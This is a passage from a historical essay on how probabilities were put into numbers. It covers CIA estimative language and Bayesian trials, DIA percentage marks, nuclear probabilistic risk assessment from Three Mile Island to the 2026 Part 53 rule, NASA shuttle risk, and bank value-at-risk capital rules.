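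The mathematicians also disagreed among themselves. Analysts who interpreted aerial photographs used "possible" roughly where Kent would have used "probable", and "probable" where he would have used "almost certain". Wark's survey, reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* and published alongside Kent's essay, found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents but much disagreement on other expressions. Kent also saw a problem with his own table. A 30 percent chance of something dangerous deserves attention, but a reader who sees the word "improbable" will probably relax.

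Rank also caused trouble. Kent asked who was going to tell the director of the CIA that he could not use the phrase he had just written on a piece of yellow paper. Foster left early, and Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and tried to convert his colleagues one at a time. He was well placed to do so, since he headed the estimates office from 1952 until he retired at the end of 1967, according to the introduction to his collected essays, *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994). The office disappeared in 1973, in a reorganization under the hostile Nixon administration. According to an editorial note that now accompanies Kent's essay, his efforts to quantify judgments "did not prevail".

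### Updating the odds of a war

Kent had used numbers to define words. In 1967 the CIA began to study whether analysts could calculate with them. Zlotnick, in *A Theorem for Prediction*, described early experiments with Bayes' theorem, which engineers also use to revise failure rates. A later paper by the same CIA analyst, Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, gave the rule in its simplest form:

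R = P × L.

P is the odds of one hypothesis against another before a new piece of evidence arrives, and R is the odds afterward. L, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is.

Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an invasion at 25 percent, which means odds of 1 to 3. Reports then arrive that foreign troops are moving to the border. In Zlotnick's example, the analyst judges this twice as likely if war is imminent as if it is not, so L is 2. The new odds are

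(1/3) × 2 = 2/3,

or 2 to 3, which is a probability of 40 percent. That figure becomes the starting point for the next piece of evidence.

After first estimating how likely war is, the analyst only has to judge how well each new piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. Zlotnick thought this would help because some psychologists had found that people are better at judging single pieces of evidence than at combining them, and because analysts would not have to defend a conclusion they had already announced.

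The multiplication can go wrong in the same way as the calculation for the two pumps. If a second report of troop movements also has a ratio of 2, the odds rise to 4 to 3, or 57 percent. But if both reports describe the same trains, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 40 percent. Zlotnick described a less obvious case. After weeks of threats and military alerts, an analyst may believe that if the big power does not invade, it will at least apply heavy pressure. Troops at the border fit that belief almost as well as they fit an invasion, so the ratio falls to about 1 and the odds hardly move when a warning matters most. Analysts may also distrust evidence because it contradicts what they already believe. In 1962 refugees reported seeing missiles in Cuba, and an analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never send missiles there had a reason to distrust the refugees. Zlotnick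 pointed out that ordinary analysis has all these weaknesses too.

Fisk's *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* reports a trial during a real crisis. In August 1969 several intelligence officers warned that the Soviet Union would probably launch a major attack on China within a month. Six senior CIA analysts put the chance of an attack in September at 20, 20, 25, 35, 40 and 85 percent. Each week they gave a new intuitive estimate. They also assessed a common list of events, such as the fact that the Soviet army had not called up its reservists, and a formula converted those assessments into a second estimate.

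The Soviet Union did not attack. For five of the six analysts, the calculated probability had always been lower than the intuitive one, and therefore closer to the outcome. For the sixth, who had started at 85 percent, the calculated probability was always higher. This is weak evidence for the formula, since any procedure that lowered most estimates would also have moved them closer to the outcome. Fisk put more weight on the written record. Before the trial, analysts who disagreed had accused each other of overlooking facts, and nobody could check. The record let a supervisor see which event they disagreed about. One analyst had treated the Soviet premier's visit to Peking that September as irrelevant, and another had treated it as a strong sign that there would be no war.

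In late 1973, the CIA's Office of Political Research began a longer trial to estimate whether North Vietnam would launch a major offensive against the South. The United States Intelligence Board, which brought the agencies together, ordered a parallel trial with analysts from outside the CIA. According to an internal critique by the CIA (1974), the analysts' attitudes at first ranged from skepticism to "scarcely veiled hostility". Most then found that the work took between half an hour and two hours a week, and they grew used to stating judgments in numbers. When the calculated estimates fell, the analysts' intuitive ones tended to fall a week or two later. The CIA took this as a sign that the formula corrected their habit of clinging to old positions, though they may simply have got used to the figure in front of them.

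No major offensive occurred before the reports ended in June 1974, so the trial could not show whether the method would have warned of one. South Vietnam fell the next year. Edward Proctor, who ran the CIA's analytical directorate, liked having each analyst deal with every piece of evidence, but he complained that the critique did not cover what should happen next. "It does us little good to experiment with new techniques," he wrote, if the agency did nothing with them afterward.

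The office continued to issue regular reports on the chance of war between the Soviet Union and China and between Israel and its neighbors. In an example Schweitzer gave in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, a gloomy remark about the economy by Israel's finance minister raised the estimated chance of an Israeli attack on Syria only from 10 to 12 percent. Readers liked the charts, although Schweitzer admitted that this might have been more because they were brief than because the method was valid. In the early studies, each line on the chart had an analyst's name beside it, and some analysts shaded their judgments of the evidence to move their line where they wanted it. The office then removed the names and gave the analysts a separate, signed chart for their hunches. By 1976, the reports' only correct predictions had been that wars would not happen.

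The CIA nevertheless issued a handbook on the method in June 1975. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014), a history of these efforts, quotes the handbook's finding that moving analysts from words to numbers was "relatively easy". The experience with the initially hostile Vietnam analysts supports this, at least for small groups with a coordinator to help them. *Quantitative Approaches To Political Intelligence* (Heuer, 1979), a book on the CIA's wider program of such methods, includes a chapter on the Middle East work.

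### The experiment of January 1976

The strongest demand for numbers came from the Pentagon. In 1971 President Nixon, unhappy with the quality of intelligence, set up a National Security Council committee through which users could criticize it. Andrew Marshall, who worked on the committee, told the agencies in June 1973 that their ways of conveying uncertainty were "unsatisfactory" and enclosed a paper on alternatives, most of them numerical. An official who reviewed intelligence products commented that people had been discussing the matter for more than ten years, with results that were "not thus far impressive".

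Marchio traces the pressure that followed mostly to Robert Ellsworth, who became deputy secretary of defense, and his aide Anthony Cordesman. In May 1975 Cordesman sent the committee's working group a list of complaints, only some of which were about numbers. He said estimates often buried the limits of the evidence in footnotes, failed to separate reasoning from actual intelligence, and did not quantify uncertainty or explain how anyone had measured it.

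The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the Pentagon, was a promising place to try percentages. General Daniel Graham, its director until shortly before the experiment, had worked under Kent, and the DIA had printed Kent's table inside the covers of its estimates. General Samuel Wilson, who took over the agency in May 1976, credited Graham with the idea. Both were tired of the usual vocabulary, and Wilson told Marchio they had agreed that "if the weatherman could use numbers and be more precise", intelligence analysts could do better too.

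The Intelligence Community Staff's *Review of National Intelligence* (1976) reports that in January 1976 DIA analysts began adding two marks to selected Defense Intelligence Notices, which covered current events, and to some other reports. A percentage gave the probability that a judgment was valid, and a letter gave the analyst's confidence in the source material: A for high, B for medium and C for low. An analyst who marked a judgment 70 percent and C thought it was probably right but had little confidence in the sources.

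At the end of the trial, the DIA asked 750 readers of the notices what they thought, and 128 replied. A majority favored the percentages. They said the numbers gave them more confidence in the information and in the DIA's judgment, and made briefings based on the reports more credible. They showed little enthusiasm for the letters. As a group, they thought expressions of uncertainty would be most useful in reports on current events, somewhat less useful in estimates of the future, and least useful in basic reference material.

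This support was weaker than it looks, because only 17 percent of the readers answered. A majority could have been as few as 65 people, and those who liked the idea may have been more willing to reply. The DIA should also have been a little worried that readers trusted the reports more because they contained percentages, since nobody had yet shown that the analysts were well calibrated.

In July 1976 the DIA decided to put percentages on all major judgments and projections in the notices and to drop the letters. It planned similar trials in its estimates and in some of its reports on the organization of foreign armed forces. Two government training centers began preparing courses for its staff. Percentages had become routine in the notices within about six months, but neither Marchio nor the Intelligence Community Staff mentions a Pentagon decision that would have been different without the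 percentages.

### How the percentages faded

The notices carried percentages at least until August 1977. Wilson and Donald Mathis, an analyst who had written some of the notices, remembered the practice, and Marchio concluded from their recollections that it probably lasted in some form for another two years. He found no document that explains why it stopped. The journal had reported the experiment in its final issue, so it could not follow up. Its staff had other work to do and too few people.

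Marchio's main explanation is that the sponsors left. President Ford abolished the National Security Council's committee early in 1976, Ellsworth left office in January 1977, and Wilson retired that August. General Eugene Tighe, the next director, had said in 1975 that he doubted whether explicit statements of uncertainty "could be done or would be useful".

The dates fit this explanation only loosely. After the committee had gone, the DIA extended the percentages to all major judgments in the notices. If the recollections are right, the practice also survived for about two years under a skeptical director. The loss of its sponsors may explain when the practice ended less well than it explains why the DIA did not improve it and why other agencies did not copy it.

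Mathis gave a different explanation. He said percentages "did not always work well", partly because some analysts had too little training and partly because the DIA did not consistently track whether their judgments were accurate. The DIA, which had borrowed the use of percentages from weather forecasters, could probably have checked many judgments about current events within weeks or months. Without such a record, an analyst could not learn, for example, that events he called 70 percent likely happened closer to 50 percent of the time. Supporters of the practice also had little to show a new director except a survey of readers' opinions.

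Training did not help much outside the DIA. In August 1977 a center at the CIA announced a course in statistics for analysts and their managers. One CIA graduate recalled that when he returned to his office, he found no support for applying it to political analysis. This is a single recollection, but a study for the State Department, summarized by the Intelligence Community Staff, had also found that the department's analysts seldom used quantitative techniques.

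Demand was weak as well. In April 1977 the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published a study based on interviews with 97 users and producers of intelligence. They did not seem much concerned about words like "probably", even though the study acknowledged that readers understood such words differently. None of them mentioned the experiments with numerical scales as an example to follow. However, the study covered national estimates, whereas the DIA's readers had liked percentages best in reports on current events. Some of those readers still liked percentages in May 1978, when the White House budget office conducted a survey. In it, staff of the Pentagon's international security office, which Ellsworth had once headed, singled out the DIA's "use of quantitative confidence statements" for praise.

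An earlier study by the same CIA center may explain why so few others cared. It found that policy makers had little confidence in most predictions, whether from the CIA or from the agencies jointly, and were more interested in the basis for a judgment than in the judgment itself. They wanted to know which forces were at work and what the United States could do about them, neither of which they could learn from a percentage. Some of Cordesman's complaints had also been about missing evidence and reasoning, which analysts could supply without giving numbers.

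Marchio adds that congressional investigations, budget cuts and a series of foreign crises distracted the agencies in these years. Several analysts in the experiment had also warned that a percentage could make a hunch look more exact than it was. Researchers did not test that objection until decades later. The surviving record does not show how much any of these factors influenced the people who let the practice lapse.

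### From "very low" to "very high"

Interest in numerical probabilities outlasted the experiment. In December 1978 an academic recommended putting them into national estimates. Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, wrote to a deputy that using them, "no matter how subjective", would bring out uncertainty as much as produce firm predictions. In 1982 a senior officer responsible for estimates of conventional military forces sent Kent's essay to the chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which by then oversaw the national estimates. He wrote in his covering note that the poets seemed to be on top again. But he also cited a DIA publication as proof that "quantification remains a popular art", so some of the agency's analysts were evidently still using numbers.

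According to Marchio, the July 1983 national estimate *The Soviet Space Program* did include a numerical scale for the likelihood of various Soviet developments. A note at the front set out five steps, from "very low", meaning less than 10 percent, to "very high", meaning more than 90 percent.

This was Kent's method more than the DIA's. The analyst chose a phrase, and the reader could look up the range it stood for. Anyone who kept the estimates could later check roughly whether nine in ten of the "very high" developments had happened. The agencies' later analytic standards pair words with percentages in much the same way. Such a scale suits questions with odds near the middle, but it is of little use for rare disasters, which all fall into the bottom step. In 1983, a one-in-twelve chance of war and the core melt that Rasmussen's team put at one in 20,000 a year would both have been rated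 "very low."

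## The return of risk assessment to reactors and spaceflight, 1979 to 2026

On March 28, 1979, ten weeks after the NRC disowned the summary of WASH-1400, the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A maintenance error kept the backup pumps from delivering water. A relief valve opened as designed to lower the pressure, then stuck open, but the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. As coolant escaped, they shut off pumps that the core needed, and part of the core melted. The containment held, and the public received no significant dose of radiation.

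Rasmussen's team had ranked small leaks and human error above the rupture of a large pipe, and the Lewis group had complained that the NRC was neglecting both. Bartel notes that the team had studied a plant from another manufacturer, and that none of its accident sequences had operators turning off the pumps because they misread an instrument. But the team had foreseen the right kind of accident, and had expected the containment to hold in most cases.

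If the partial melt counts as a core melt, the accident was evidence against the team's overall figure of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. At that frequency, the chance of a melt in the 300 or so reactor-years of experience with large reactors was only 1.5 percent. At one in 1,000, it would have been 26 percent, so by the rule that Zlotnick had taught CIA analysts, the accident raised the odds of the higher frequency against the lower one about seventeenfold. The method therefore regained its standing because of the study's ranking of accidents, which the NRC had told its staff to keep using. Robert Bernero, an NRC official quoted in Lochbaum's *Failing the Grade* (2000), said in 1983 that the nuclear community "got hung up on the safety-goal application" and passed over uses that had anticipated such an accident.

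### Manuals, near misses and five plants

The NRC's own inquiry into the accident recommended much wider use of quantitative risk analysis. Saul Levine's planned research now began at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories. The NRC published its handbook on fault trees in 1981, and in 1983 two engineering societies published an NRC-sponsored guide to the whole procedure. Engineers could now carry out a PRA without learning the method from Rasmussen himself, and reviewers could check their work against the published guides.

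At the Lewis group's suggestion, the NRC also started a program in 1979 to examine real mishaps at plants and calculate how close each had come to damaging the core. Near misses were useful because they happen every year, while core damage is too rare to test an estimate.

The companies running the Zion plant near Chicago and Indian Point near New York commissioned their own PRAs when the NRC was considering expensive extra protection for reactors close to large cities. In 1981 the industry began a joint program on severe accidents, which concluded by 1984 that such accidents were extremely unlikely and would release less radioactivity than earlier studies had calculated. According to Bartel, the program was meant to head off new rules. Risk assessment was again being used to reassure, but the owners now had to defend their numbers to a regulator that could do the same calculations.

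NUREG-1150, the NRC's successor to WASH-1400, covered five plants and drew on 15 more years of research and operation. Outside panels criticized a first draft in 1987, and the staff and its contractors revised it. Another panel, led by Herbert Kouts of the Lewis group, reviewed the second draft before the final version came out in December 1990. The analysts trained their experts in judging probabilities and recorded the reasons for each judgment. Overall, the plants looked somewhat safer than in 1975, except for Zion. Zion's estimated core damage frequency was about one in 3,000 per year, mostly because so much equipment depended on one cooling-water system. Zion's owner agreed to changes that brought the estimate down to about one in 16,000.

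Other findings took longer to act on. WASH-1400 had identified the loss of all alternating-current power as an important way a core could melt, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. That year it also required every plant owner to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. The owners could choose their method, and all of them chose PRA. When the commission declared in 1995 that PRA use "should be increased in all regulatory matters" as far as methods and data allowed, nearly every plant already had a model.

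### How safe is safe enough

The accident also forced the NRC to define the safety goals that risk calculations were meant to serve. White (2024), in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*, traces these goals to the recommendations of the presidential commission on Three Mile Island. The NRC proposed goals in February 1982, adopted a version for a two-year trial in March 1983, and finalized them in August 1986.

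The commissioners started from the principle that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to the lives of the people around it. To put a number on "significant," they chose 0.1 percent of the risk that people already ran, although many in the industry had asked for 1 percent. The figure was a choice about how little a neighbor should have to worry, since the commissioners acknowledged that a plant slightly over it would not thereby pose a significant added risk.

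About 5 in every 10,000 Americans died in accidents of all kinds each year. The goal for prompt deaths from a reactor accident is therefore

0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5/10,000,000,

or 5 in 10 million a year. It applies, as Kadak (2008), in *Safety Goals*, explains, to an average person living within a mile of the site boundary. About 2 in 1,000 Americans died of cancer each year, so the same arithmetic gives a cancer goal of 2 in a million.

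Nobody can observe whether a plant meets goals like these, and calculating it means following each accident through the containment, the weather and the evacuation. The NRC's staff looked for something easier to calculate. They took a large reactor and a very bad accident, in which radioactivity bypasses the containment soon after the core melts. After such a release, they estimated, an average person within a mile would have about a 3 percent chance of dying promptly. Suppose that a plant damages its core once in 10,000 years and that one such accident in ten leads to a large early release. The neighbor's yearly risk is

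1/10,000 × 1/10 × 0.03 = 3/10,000,000,

which is inside the goal. A plant with a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 and a containment that works nine times in ten should thus meet the health goal, without anyone having to calculate deaths.

The substitution is cautious for a big reactor, but White points out that the same limit on core damage frequency would be needlessly strict for a 5-megawatt microreactor, which holds far less radioactivity. Another limitation is that the goals concern the risk to the average neighbor, regardless of how many neighbors there are. A plant beside a city and one in a desert can pass with the same score, although the curves Kaplan and Garrick wanted would differ greatly for the two plants.

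The NRC never made the policy a regulation, but used it mainly in its guidelines for judging whether a new requirement on existing plants was worth imposing, and in later guidance on changes to individual plants.

### Testing the pumps less often

That later guidance gave owners a practical reason to maintain their models. Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC issued in 1998, is for owners who want to change the terms of a plant's license and can calculate the effect on risk. It has limits for core damage and for large early releases:

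| Increase in core damage frequency, per year | Increase in large early release frequency, per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers it, normally without asking for the plant's total risk |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Considers it if total core damage frequency is below 1 in 10,000 and total large early release frequency below 1 in 100,000 |
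| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1 million | Does not normally consider it |

Take the plant that needs its two backup pumps once in ten years. The crew tests each pump every month, and the owner would like to do it every two months. If pumps break down only while standing idle, a fault will now go unnoticed for twice as long on average, so each pump's chance of failing when needed doubles, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. With 5 percent of failures sharing a cause, the chance of losing both becomes

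(0.95 × 0.002)² + 0.05 × 0.002 ≈ 0.000104,

compared with 0.000051 before. Assume that losing both pumps always damages the core. The increase in core damage frequency is then

0.1 × (0.000104 − 0.000051) ≈ 0.0000053,

or about 5 in a million per year, which falls in the middle row. Suppose the plant's total was 40 in a million. It rises to about 45 in a million, still well under one in 10,000. If one core-damage accident in ten causes a large early release, that frequency rises by 0.5 in a million to 4.5 in a million, which also passes.

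Testing every three months would add about 11 in a million, just above the line. But an owner who used the newer national records, in which only about 2 percent of failures share a cause, would get about 5 in a million for the same interval and pass. The NRC's staff know that the choice of records can change the outcome, so they treat the boundaries as blurred and look harder at the uncertainties the closer a request is to a boundary.

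Even after passing the limits, the plant must comply with the ordinary design rules or get an explicit exemption. It must also keep its safety margins and its "defense in depth", meaning several layers of protection, so that no single failure leads to disaster. The owner must monitor the result, which in this case would show whether the pumps actually fail twice as often. NRC staff call such decisions "risk-informed" rather than "risk-based".

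This is an unusually formal way of consulting a number. A request can be rejected because of the calculation, and many owners could not have justified a request without one. Since 2000 the NRC has also used estimated increases in core damage frequency to grade many of its inspection findings, and plants with worse grades get more inspections. On this evidence PRA has taken root in American reactor regulation, though critics have good reason to doubt how thorough the checking was.

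### Twins with different odds

David Lochbaum, a nuclear safety engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, made the critics' case in detail in 2000. He objected first to the assumptions. Analysts assumed that plants followed the rules, though owners reported more than a thousand violations a year, and that designs were sound, though owners reported hundreds of design problems. They also assumed that the steel vessel around the core could not fail, and they left out the used fuel stored in pools. Most owners calculated only the chance of core damage and of containment failure, and never worked out how a release would affect people near their own plant.

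His strongest evidence came from plants that should have had similar results. Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri were built to the same design, yet some events were supposedly 10 to 20 times more likely to damage the core at Callaway. Sequoyah and Watts Bar in Tennessee also shared a design, and the company that owned both first calculated that an accident was about 13 times more likely at Watts Bar. After some recalculation, the ratio fell to two. The NRC had required the studies without setting minimum standards for them, and was now using the results to let owners reduce tests and inspections.

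Analysts count pump failures at real plants, so the rates already include pumps that failed because of age or bad maintenance, but they do not include a design error that will show up only in an accident. Twin plants can also differ for good reasons, such as local power supplies and operating procedures, but a ratio that falls from 13 to two on recalculation reflects differences between analysts more than differences between plants. The NRC in effect conceded the point about standards in 2004, when it issued a guide for judging whether a PRA was good enough for the decision it was meant to support. The guide relied on new engineering standards and on reviews by people from outside the plant.

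The missing hazards were a more serious problem. For Surry, one of the two plants in WASH-1400, NUREG-1150 used two rival sets of estimates of how often earthquakes would shake the ground. One gave a core damage frequency from earthquakes of 120 in a million per year, nearly five times the 25 in a million given by the other. Failures inside the plant came to 40 in a million, so a hazard that analysts had once dismissed as minor could be three times as large as all of those failures combined. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three core meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, and the Missouri River flooded the site of the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska.

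In late 2001 the NRC's staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that workers could look for cracks in the lid of its reactor vessel. The owner asked for more time, and the staff, relying partly on a risk estimate, let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the risk estimate was flawed. The analysts had considered cracking but not this kind of corrosion. The NRC's program on near misses later estimated the chance of core damage from the plant's condition at about 6 in 1,000, so the checking worked, but too late to inform the decision to keep the plant running.

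The NRC continued to support PRA after Davis-Besse. This may be the best sign of how well established the method had become, since a much smaller embarrassment over control rods had nearly ended its use in 1978. Still, PRA has spread more slowly than its supporters wanted. In 2012 an NRC task force proposed a formal risk-management framework for the whole agency, but by 2016 the commission had taken no policy action to adopt it.

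### Part 53 and the refusal to write down a limit

New kinds of reactor reopened the question of whether a numerical risk goal should be legally binding. Most American rules were written for large reactors cooled by ordinary water, and in 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a licensing rule that would suit any reactor technology. The staff's drafts of this rule, known as Part 53, would have required applicants for the first time to show that a plant met the 1986 health goals.

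All four commissioners voted against that. White summarizes their reasons. Annie Caputo wanted to keep the goals as a gauge of safety and cited earlier advice against making them a formal test, including advice from the NRC's staff and outside advisers. Christopher Hanson thought an exclusive metric would be unnecessarily inflexible. Bradley Crowell pointed out that the older rules did not need an overall measure of risk because their many fixed requirements together made the safety case. In March 2024 the commission told the staff to require instead a "comprehensive risk metric" that each applicant could propose.

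Few commenters on the proposal liked this. The Breakthrough Institute, a research and advocacy group, complained that the NRC had taken years to develop its own metrics but now expected an applicant to develop one during a single application. It predicted that applicants would use the health goals instead, which could then become the rule in practice. One commenter wanted a specific number. The Union of Concerned Scientists feared that such a subjective requirement would make it harder to ensure that new reactors were as safe as existing ones.

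In its published replies, the NRC (2026) kept its position except on method. It said that the health goals, including the figure of 5 in 10 million, are one acceptable choice, but applicants may propose another. It noted that "core damage" may have no useful meaning in a reactor whose fuel is already molten, and repeated that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough". On method, it now allows systematic ways of evaluating risk other than PRA. The final rule took effect on April 29, 2026. That August the NRC published a draft guide to acceptable metrics, with comments due by September 21, so applicants were still waiting for final advice on how to meet a rule already in force.

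Fixing the number in the rule would have held two applicants with equally risky plants to the same test, which is a clear advantage. But new designs have hardly any failure records, so the result would depend even more on the analyst's choices than it does for the pumps. That makes the commissioners' caution look reasonable. It also means that half a century after WASH-1400, the agency with the most experience of such numbers still won't base a decision on one alone.

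PRA has meanwhile become more important. Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* describes it as largely complementary under the older rules and central under Part 53, where applicants use it to classify equipment and plan for emergencies. In September 2026 the NRC also proposed more risk-informed rules for existing plants (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). But a rule announced in November 2026 reduces outside review. It limits the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the successor to the committee that Teller led, to new designs and other matters important to safety. The NRC says this will help it meet the licensing deadlines in a presidential order (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The committee will still review the designs with the least operating experience, where it is needed most, but it will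 have fewer chances to notice when a familiar kind of estimate has gone wrong, as happened at Davis-Besse.

### One in 100 or one in 100,000

NASA gave up on quantitative risk assessment sooner than the nuclear regulators did and took longer to return to it. During the Apollo program, it asked General Electric to calculate the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home, and General Electric put it at under 5 percent. Managers feared that the figure would do the agency irreparable harm, and the work stopped. Six of the seven crews sent to land on the Moon did so, and all seven came home. The estimate was far too low, and it left NASA with a lasting suspicion of the method.

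In 1969, two years after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts on the ground, space shuttle planners drafted numerical goals. A mission should have at least a 95 percent chance of being completed and no more than a 1 percent chance of killing or injuring anyone. NASA did not adopt these goals. Instead, its engineers listed the parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle and wrote down reasons for accepting each risk. A manager may not be able to tell from even a long, careful list of this kind which part to worry about first. NASA's retreat from fault trees also hurt the method elsewhere. The nuclear industry was adopting fault trees at about the same time, and Bartel notes that opponents of nuclear power used NASA's retreat as an argument against the reactor estimates.

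The shuttle still needed a failure probability for some purposes, such as judging the danger of launching spacecraft that carried plutonium. The range safety officer, who was responsible for protecting the public during launches, found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 24. He thought better parts and inspections might reduce that to one in 100. NASA's managers used one in 100,000. They argued that the earlier record did not apply because a vehicle with people on board gets much more care.

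Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, on the shuttle program's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, asked people at NASA for their estimates of the risk. Working engineers tended to say about one in 100, and managers about one in 100,000. He observed that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

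Twenty-five flights were enough to distinguish between these estimates, but forty years without a core melt would not have been enough for a single reactor. At a risk of one in 100 per flight, the chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights is 22 percent, compared with 0.025 percent at one in 100,000. Even the engineers' estimate was probably too low. When the shuttle was about to retire in 2011, NASA analysts recalculated the risk of the early flights using everything learned since and got roughly one in ten.

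A committee of the National Research Council urged NASA in 1988 to adopt PRA for the shuttle, and the agency began with limited studies. In one, Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck examined the tiles that protected the shuttle from the heat of reentry. They found that about 15 percent of the tiles accounted for about 85 percent of the risk, so maintenance crews could see where to spend their time. They also warned that insulation could break off during launch and hit the tiles. In 2003 a piece of foam insulation broke off and struck Columbia, and the shuttle and its crew were lost during reentry. The analysts had identified the danger from insulation, but the foam hit a carbon panel on the edge of the wing rather than a tile.

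By then NASA had published its own PRA manual, in 2002. It later modeled the whole shuttle and, by the end of the program, estimated the risk at about one in 90 per flight. For the capsules that replaced the shuttle on trips to the space station, NASA required that the chance of losing the crew be no worse than one in 270 per mission. Before SpaceX's Crew Dragon first carried astronauts in 2020, NASA estimated the chance at one in 276. A result that close to the limit is suspicious, though it may only mean that engineers stop making improvements once they meet a requirement. There were too few flights to settle the question from the flight record.

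### Why it lasted this time

Risk assessment revived at both agencies after an accident, though earlier accidents had not had that effect. The Apollo fire led only to a draft, and the Browns Ferry fire of 1975 did not end the criticism of WASH-1400. Three Mile Island and Challenger were different because somebody had already done the analysis, and the accident made it look right. Rasmussen's team had pointed to small leaks, and the range safety officer had pointed to the record of solid rockets. No comparable event made the Pentagon's analysts look right, and the DIA did not consistently track their accuracy.

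Published methods mattered because they remained available after a sponsor left, as General Wilson left the DIA. A nuclear engineer hired in 1985 could learn PRA from manuals, and by the 1990s a PRA model of the plant would already have existed. Outside review, which the NRC had done too little of in 1975, also helped PRA last. The NUREG-1150 analysts published drafts and revised their methods in response to criticism before anyone had to defend the results.

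Risk assessment probably took hold faster in nuclear regulation than at NASA because it benefited plant operators. A plant owner with a good model could ask for less frequent tests and save money every year. A shuttle manager had no license to amend, and could expect a risk model to bring mostly bad news about a vehicle that had to fly anyway. The engineering societies' guide came four years after Three Mile Island, while NASA's manual came 16 years after Challenger. The comparison is imperfect because nuclear engineers could build on WASH-1400, while NASA had to start almost from nothing. But once nuclear companies were also paying for models, the regulator no longer had to sustain the method alone.

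That support can bias the estimates, because an owner who gains from a low number has a reason to look for one. Estimates for the Tennessee plants changed substantially when their owner revised them. Standards and outside reviewers limit how much of such a change can come from wishful thinking. They could have done less at NASA in 1985, where the figure of one in 100,000 came with no calculation that anyone could check.

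## Value at risk in banks, 1994 to 2026

Traders learn their gains and losses every evening, so a bank can check its estimates of trading risk far more often than NASA or a reactor owner can check theirs. Most large banks settled on value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small, stated share of days. A bank with a 99 percent one-day VaR of $23 million should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100, but VaR doesn't measure how much more.

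### The 4:15 report

Dennis Weatherstone, the chairman of J.P. Morgan, wanted one page at 4:15 every afternoon showing how much the whole bank might lose over the next day. To measure currencies, bonds and shares in a common unit, his staff calculated how widely each price had varied from day to day and how closely the prices had moved together, then combined the results into one figure.

Suppose a bank holds shares and foreign currency, and the daily result on each has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around the average) of about $7.1 million. If the two move independently, the standard deviation of the total is

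√(7.1² + 7.1²) ≈ $10 million.

If they always move together, it is about $14 million. Correlation matters here for the same reason common-cause failures matter for the two pumps. It is hard to estimate for a crisis, when many prices may fall at once.

In October 1994 J.P. Morgan published its method and data for free under the name RiskMetrics. The bank said it wanted more openness about market risk, a common benchmark and better advice for its clients. It also stood to gain if regulators came to favor methods like its own. *Market Hails Morgan Release Of Risk Management System*, in the trade newsletter FX Markets, reported that observers thought the release fitted well with proposals on risk disclosure that central bankers had just published.

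The method spread quickly. J.P. Morgan turned the group into a separate company, RiskMetrics, in 1998 because clients wanted more help than its staff could give. RiskMetrics later said that about 100,000 copies of its technical document had been printed. The document served the same purpose as the reactor engineers' published guides.

### Capital from a bank's own model

Regulators require banks to hold capital, mainly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders suffer. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the main financial centers, writes common standards that its members turn into national rules. In 1993 it proposed a standard formula for the capital needed to cover trading losses. Banks asked regulators to base the requirement on the banks' own risk models, called internal models, instead. The committee agreed, and its *Overview of the Amendment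 to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) gives the terms. A bank had to calculate a 99 percent VaR every day for a ten-day price movement, using at least a year of data. Its capital charge would be the previous day's VaR or three times the average daily VaR over the last 60 business days, whichever was higher.

Take the bank whose daily results have a standard deviation of $10 million, and assume that they follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, around an average of zero. One percent of results then lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below zero, so the one-day VaR is

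2.33 × $10 million ≈ $23 million.

Independent daily movements partly cancel out, so the ten-day figure grows with the square root of ten:

$23.3 million × √10 ≈ $74 million.

If the VaR stays the same for 60 days, the capital charge is three times that, or about $221 million.

If the bell curve were right, the chance of losing more than $221 million in ten days would be below one in 500 billion. The committee chose the factor of three because large price movements are more common than the curve implies, the past may be a poor guide to the future, and models cannot capture exceptional events. The models also miss positions that traders open and close within a day. Some banks replied that their models were precise enough to need no factor. The factor was a judgment, but everyone could see how much the committee had allowed for error, whereas the error ranges in WASH-1400 had hidden how much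 the analysts did not know.

The committee relented on correlation. Its 1995 proposal would have made banks add up the VaR of each asset class, as if all the classes would have their worst day together. The bank with shares and currency would have needed more than $310 million of capital. The final version let banks take diversification into account if their supervisor was satisfied with how they measured it. That lowers this bank's charge to $221 million if its shares and currency are independent.

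American regulators published their version of the rule that September (Federal Register, 1996). In December the Basle Committee (1996) used the portfolios of several major banks to confirm that banks would generally need less capital under internal models than under the standard formula. The Committee saw this as a proper reward for diversification and good modeling. Banks could now save money by maintaining a risk model, and reactor owners soon could too.

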